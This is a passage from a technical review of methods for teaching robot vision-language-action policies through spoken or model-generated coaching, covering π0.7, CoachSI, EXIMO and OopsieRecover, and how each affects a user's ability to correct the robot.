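Ai and colleagues call these tasks unseen because their own robot data contain no recordings of anyone doing them. The robot had still learned something about similar appliances from videos of people and recordings from other laboratories.

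Physical Intelligence searched the training data for the closest examples. In two recordings from a home, a robot handles an air fryer basket, once to push it in and once to put it on the counter. Another recording, from an open-source collection called DROID that was made with a different robot arm, shows a task very close to loading a sweet potato. The Decoder's critical article *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the arm in this recording opens an air fryer drawer and places a bottle inside.

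Together, these recordings contain examples of opening an air fryer, putting something in it and closing it. They come from other settings, and one comes from a different kind of robot, so π0.7 still had to adapt the movements. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with a dataset this large, they can't be certain which tasks are new. They argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar skills, and that the difference matters little in practice.

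What the robot has already seen matters less to someone who just wants to use an air fryer than to someone who wants to know whether coaching will work with another appliance. If the robot needs to have seen a similar object in use, coaching may fail with an unusual one. The air fryer result shows that a few loosely related recordings can be enough, but not what happens without them.

### Training a high-level policy on the coaching

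After several coaching sessions, the developers fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 to give the commands itself. This high-level policy receives the camera images, the task and the earlier commands, and outputs the next command. The earlier commands can resolve ambiguities in the images. For example, a closed toaster oven may look much the same before the bagel goes in and after it comes out.

The training data pair the coach's words with the robot's observations, as in YAY Robot's fine-tuning, but they cover the whole task instead of only the moments when something went wrong. The unchanged low-level policy produced the movements, so nobody had to teleoperate the robot.

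Ai and colleagues tested the new high-level policy on five tasks: the three above, scooping rice into a rice cooker, and moving a plate of food from a microwave to a fridge. In the robot's training data, food had only been moved the other way, from the fridge to the microwave. On all five tasks, the robot made roughly as much progress with the new policy as with a live coach. These results, too, appear only in a bar chart without printed values.

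The high-level policy matched the coach, which suggests that it learned which command to give and when. It was unlikely to do much better than the coach, because the same low-level policy carried out the commands in both cases. The rice task is the weakest evidence, since π0.7 can do it from a single instruction, without coaching.

The paper doesn't show how much the high-level policy can adapt. It doesn't give the number of coaching sessions or report a test in a kitchen other than the one used for coaching. If the kitchen stayed the same and little went wrong, a fixed list of the coach's commands might have done almost as well. YAY Robot's learned policy clearly beat such a list, and the same comparison would be useful here.

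### Storing the lesson in the action-producing policy

Developers can also use coached runs to train the policy that produces the actions, so that it no longer needs step-by-step commands. Tao and colleagues' CoachSI, which uses a vision-language model as the coach, does this with 18 long tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as filling a kettle or heating a mug.

The policy succeeded 79.2% of the time on tasks that need only one skill. On longer tasks it often stalled, sometimes right next to the object it needed. Tao and colleagues collected 500 of these stalls from this policy and a second one, and restarted the simulator from each with different instructions. With the original task instruction, 97% of the new attempts made no further progress within 320 steps.

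Naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it. Rewording the original instruction made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the information in the command, not the new wording. The increase was 10.5 percentage points, which works out to a rise from about 3% to about 13%. The robot still didn't complete the next step in the time measured in almost nine out of ten attempts, so Tao and colleagues' conclusion that the right instruction resolves the stall is too strong.

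The coach was Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that received no further training. Its coaching, based on camera images and the prepared list of steps, produced 91% of the improvement that came from always naming the correct step.

Tao and colleagues then ran the robot with this kind of coaching in 100 scenes per task and kept the 694 successful runs. About a third of these started from positions in which the robot failed without a coach. They then replaced the coach's instructions in each run with the original instruction. A run directed with "pick the croissant from the plate and place it in the pan" and then "turn on the front right burner of the stove" thus became an example of how to carry out the whole instruction.

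The benefit of coaching depended on this relabeling. With it, the robot later succeeded in 59.3% of its runs without a coach. When the researchers left the coaching commands in the training data, the robot succeeded in 51.7%, about the same as after training on its own unassisted successes.

The policy is a world action model, which predicts upcoming video frames and uses them to choose its movements. The video part learned to predict the next step of the task, and the unchanged action part turned that prediction into movement.

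The tests used 20 simulated kitchens that the robot hadn't encountered while collecting the data. Success rates rose on 14 of the 18 tasks, including from 18.3% to 70.0% for filling the kettle and from 41.7% to 86.7% for heating the mug. The gains were larger on tasks where coaching had produced more successes that the robot couldn't achieve alone.

### Why a poor live coach can be a good teacher

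Live coaching lowered the original policy's success rate from 47.4% to 41.9%, although it rescued 28.7% of the runs in which the policy would have failed. These figures imply that the coach rescued about 15% of all runs and spoiled about 21%. None of the spoiled runs entered the training data.

Live guidance doesn't always have this drawback. In *EXIMO* (Sukhija, Groth et al., 2026), Gemini guided a VLA from Google DeepMind through 22 simulated tasks with a two-armed robot. Some tasks required several steps, such as putting a plate and a bowl on a rack, and others required some reasoning, such as "put the fruit the monkey likes to eat in the bowl". Gemini wrote its own commands instead of choosing them from a list, and its guidance clearly raised the success rate during the run.

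The results probably differ partly because CoachSI's policy had trained on long tasks and could already complete almost half of its test runs, so a coach could turn many successes into failures. The tasks in *EXIMO* were outside the VLA's training, so there were fewer successes to disrupt. Gemini may also have been the better coach.

Sukhija and colleagues also fine-tuned the VLA on the successful runs, after replacing Gemini's commands with the original task. The resulting policy did better alone than the original policy did with Gemini's help. Unlike CoachSI, this training changed how the VLA predicts actions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to make small adjustments to the VLA's movements, which raised the success rate again.

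*What Can a VLA Learn from the Agent That Calls It?* (2026) applies the idea to robots that search a building for an object. A language model gives the VLA short goals, but it also moves the robot itself and decides when to stop. The training data pair all of this motion with the original instruction, as if the VLA had produced it. The VLA can therefore learn from the language model's movements as well as its own, whereas CoachSI's coach never supplies movements. The VLA also has to learn when to stop, because it will later work without the language model.

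### Storing a correction outside the policy

In OopsieRecover, a system by Bahety and colleagues, an operator takes over from the robot and explains why. The researchers call this combination of movement and explanation a semantic intervention. The system stores each lesson as a small program.

Suppose the robot is about to knock a mug against a coffee machine. The person steers the mug clear, explains the problem and returns control to the robot. The software then works as follows:

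1. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects, here the mug and part of the machine, and other software tracks each of them as a set of points in space.
2. The model writes a program that scores the situation. A higher score means a worse one.
3. The software compares the program with the recording. The score must be higher just before the person took over than during the correction, or the model has to revise the program.
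4. In later runs, a score above a certain threshold triggers the correction. The VLA proposes several action chunks, and the software predicts how each would move the tracked points and picks the one with the lowest total score.

The score has three parts:

$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

$C_{\text{gate}}$ is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise, so a rule about coffee machines doesn't affect the robot when it is doing something else. $C_{\text{correction}}$ penalizes the unwanted behavior, such as leaving too little space between the mug and the machine. $C_{\text{task}}$ favors movements that make progress on the task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

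The rule can apply in other places because it refers to objects rather than to a recorded movement. Bahety and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: placing a mug under a coffee machine, closing a blender and starting a kettle. OopsieRecover did significantly better than every other method when the objects had moved and when the whole scene was new.

On a real arm, with three to six corrections per task, it had a statistically significant lead in the original situation and in new scenes. When only the positions of the objects changed, it didn't do significantly better than the uncorrected VLA.

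In another test, the researchers used one correction to teach the system to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle, then deliberately drove the robot toward the handle in ten new scenes. The system prevented a collision every time, but with only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to about 72%.

This method teaches a robot what to avoid or how to do a step it already attempts. Unlike a coach, it doesn't provide the steps of a new task. Its rules describe positions and distances, so they can't express "press harder". They also can't help if none of the proposed movements is good.

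A lesson can also stay outside the policy as text. In *Recursive Harness Distillation across Agents for Robot Manipulation* (2026), a strong model works with a VLA and writes a playbook on when and how to intervene. A lighter model then uses the playbook to guide the VLA, and the strong model revises the playbook based on the results.

### Whether a person can still correct the robot

The place where a lesson is stored affects what a user can do when the robot makes its next mistake:

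| | π0.7 after coaching | CoachSI | OopsieRecover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | a person, using words | a model that picks steps from a list | a person, using teleoperation and words |
| What changes | the high-level policy | the policy that produces the actions | programs outside the policy |
| What the robot needs afterwards | a model that writes each step | only the task instruction | object tracking and a way to predict movements |
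| Can a user replace the next step? | yes, through the same input | not tested | not tested |
| Tests in new scenes | none reported | 20 simulated kitchens | simulated and real |

With π0.7, the high-level policy's next command is ordinary text, so a user can read it and replace it just as the coach did. The developers can then add the new command to the training data. This approach also leaves the low-level policy's other skills unchanged. The drawback is that a second model has to run whenever the robot works alone.

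CoachSI's policy needs no second model, but it doesn't output its next step as text. If the robot stalls in front of the stove, the user can't read what it was going to do. They could still replace the task instruction with "turn on the front right burner of the stove", which is how the coach guided the policy before training. Tao and colleagues didn't test whether this still works after training. It may, because 80% of the training samples came from ordinary human demonstrations and the action part stayed frozen. Single-step instructions are more likely to stop working with *EXIMO*, since its fine-tuning changes how the VLA acts and uses only whole-task instructions.

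### Whether a model can replace the coach

The CoachSI results show that a general-purpose model can often recognize the next step from camera images. But the researchers had already divided each task into steps and worded them the way the policy expected. With the air fryer, finding commands the robot could follow was a large part of the work. *EXIMO* is better evidence that a model can also find such commands, because Gemini wrote its own. Gemini also guided the steerable policy through most steps of its tasks on a real robot, although it had a description of which kinds of command worked best.

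None of these studies compares a person with a model as the coach for the same unfamiliar tasks. A person is probably still the safer choice for live guidance, where a wrong command can ruin a run or spill something. Many mistakes are tolerable when the coach is only collecting training data, as long as something reliably separates successful runs from failures.

In CoachSI and *EXIMO*, the simulator judged each run perfectly. On a real robot, a person or another model would have to judge the runs, and someone would have to reset the scene between them, for example by putting the sweet potato back on the counter. Sukhija and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model as the judge, but the policy would also learn from any failed runs that model accepted.
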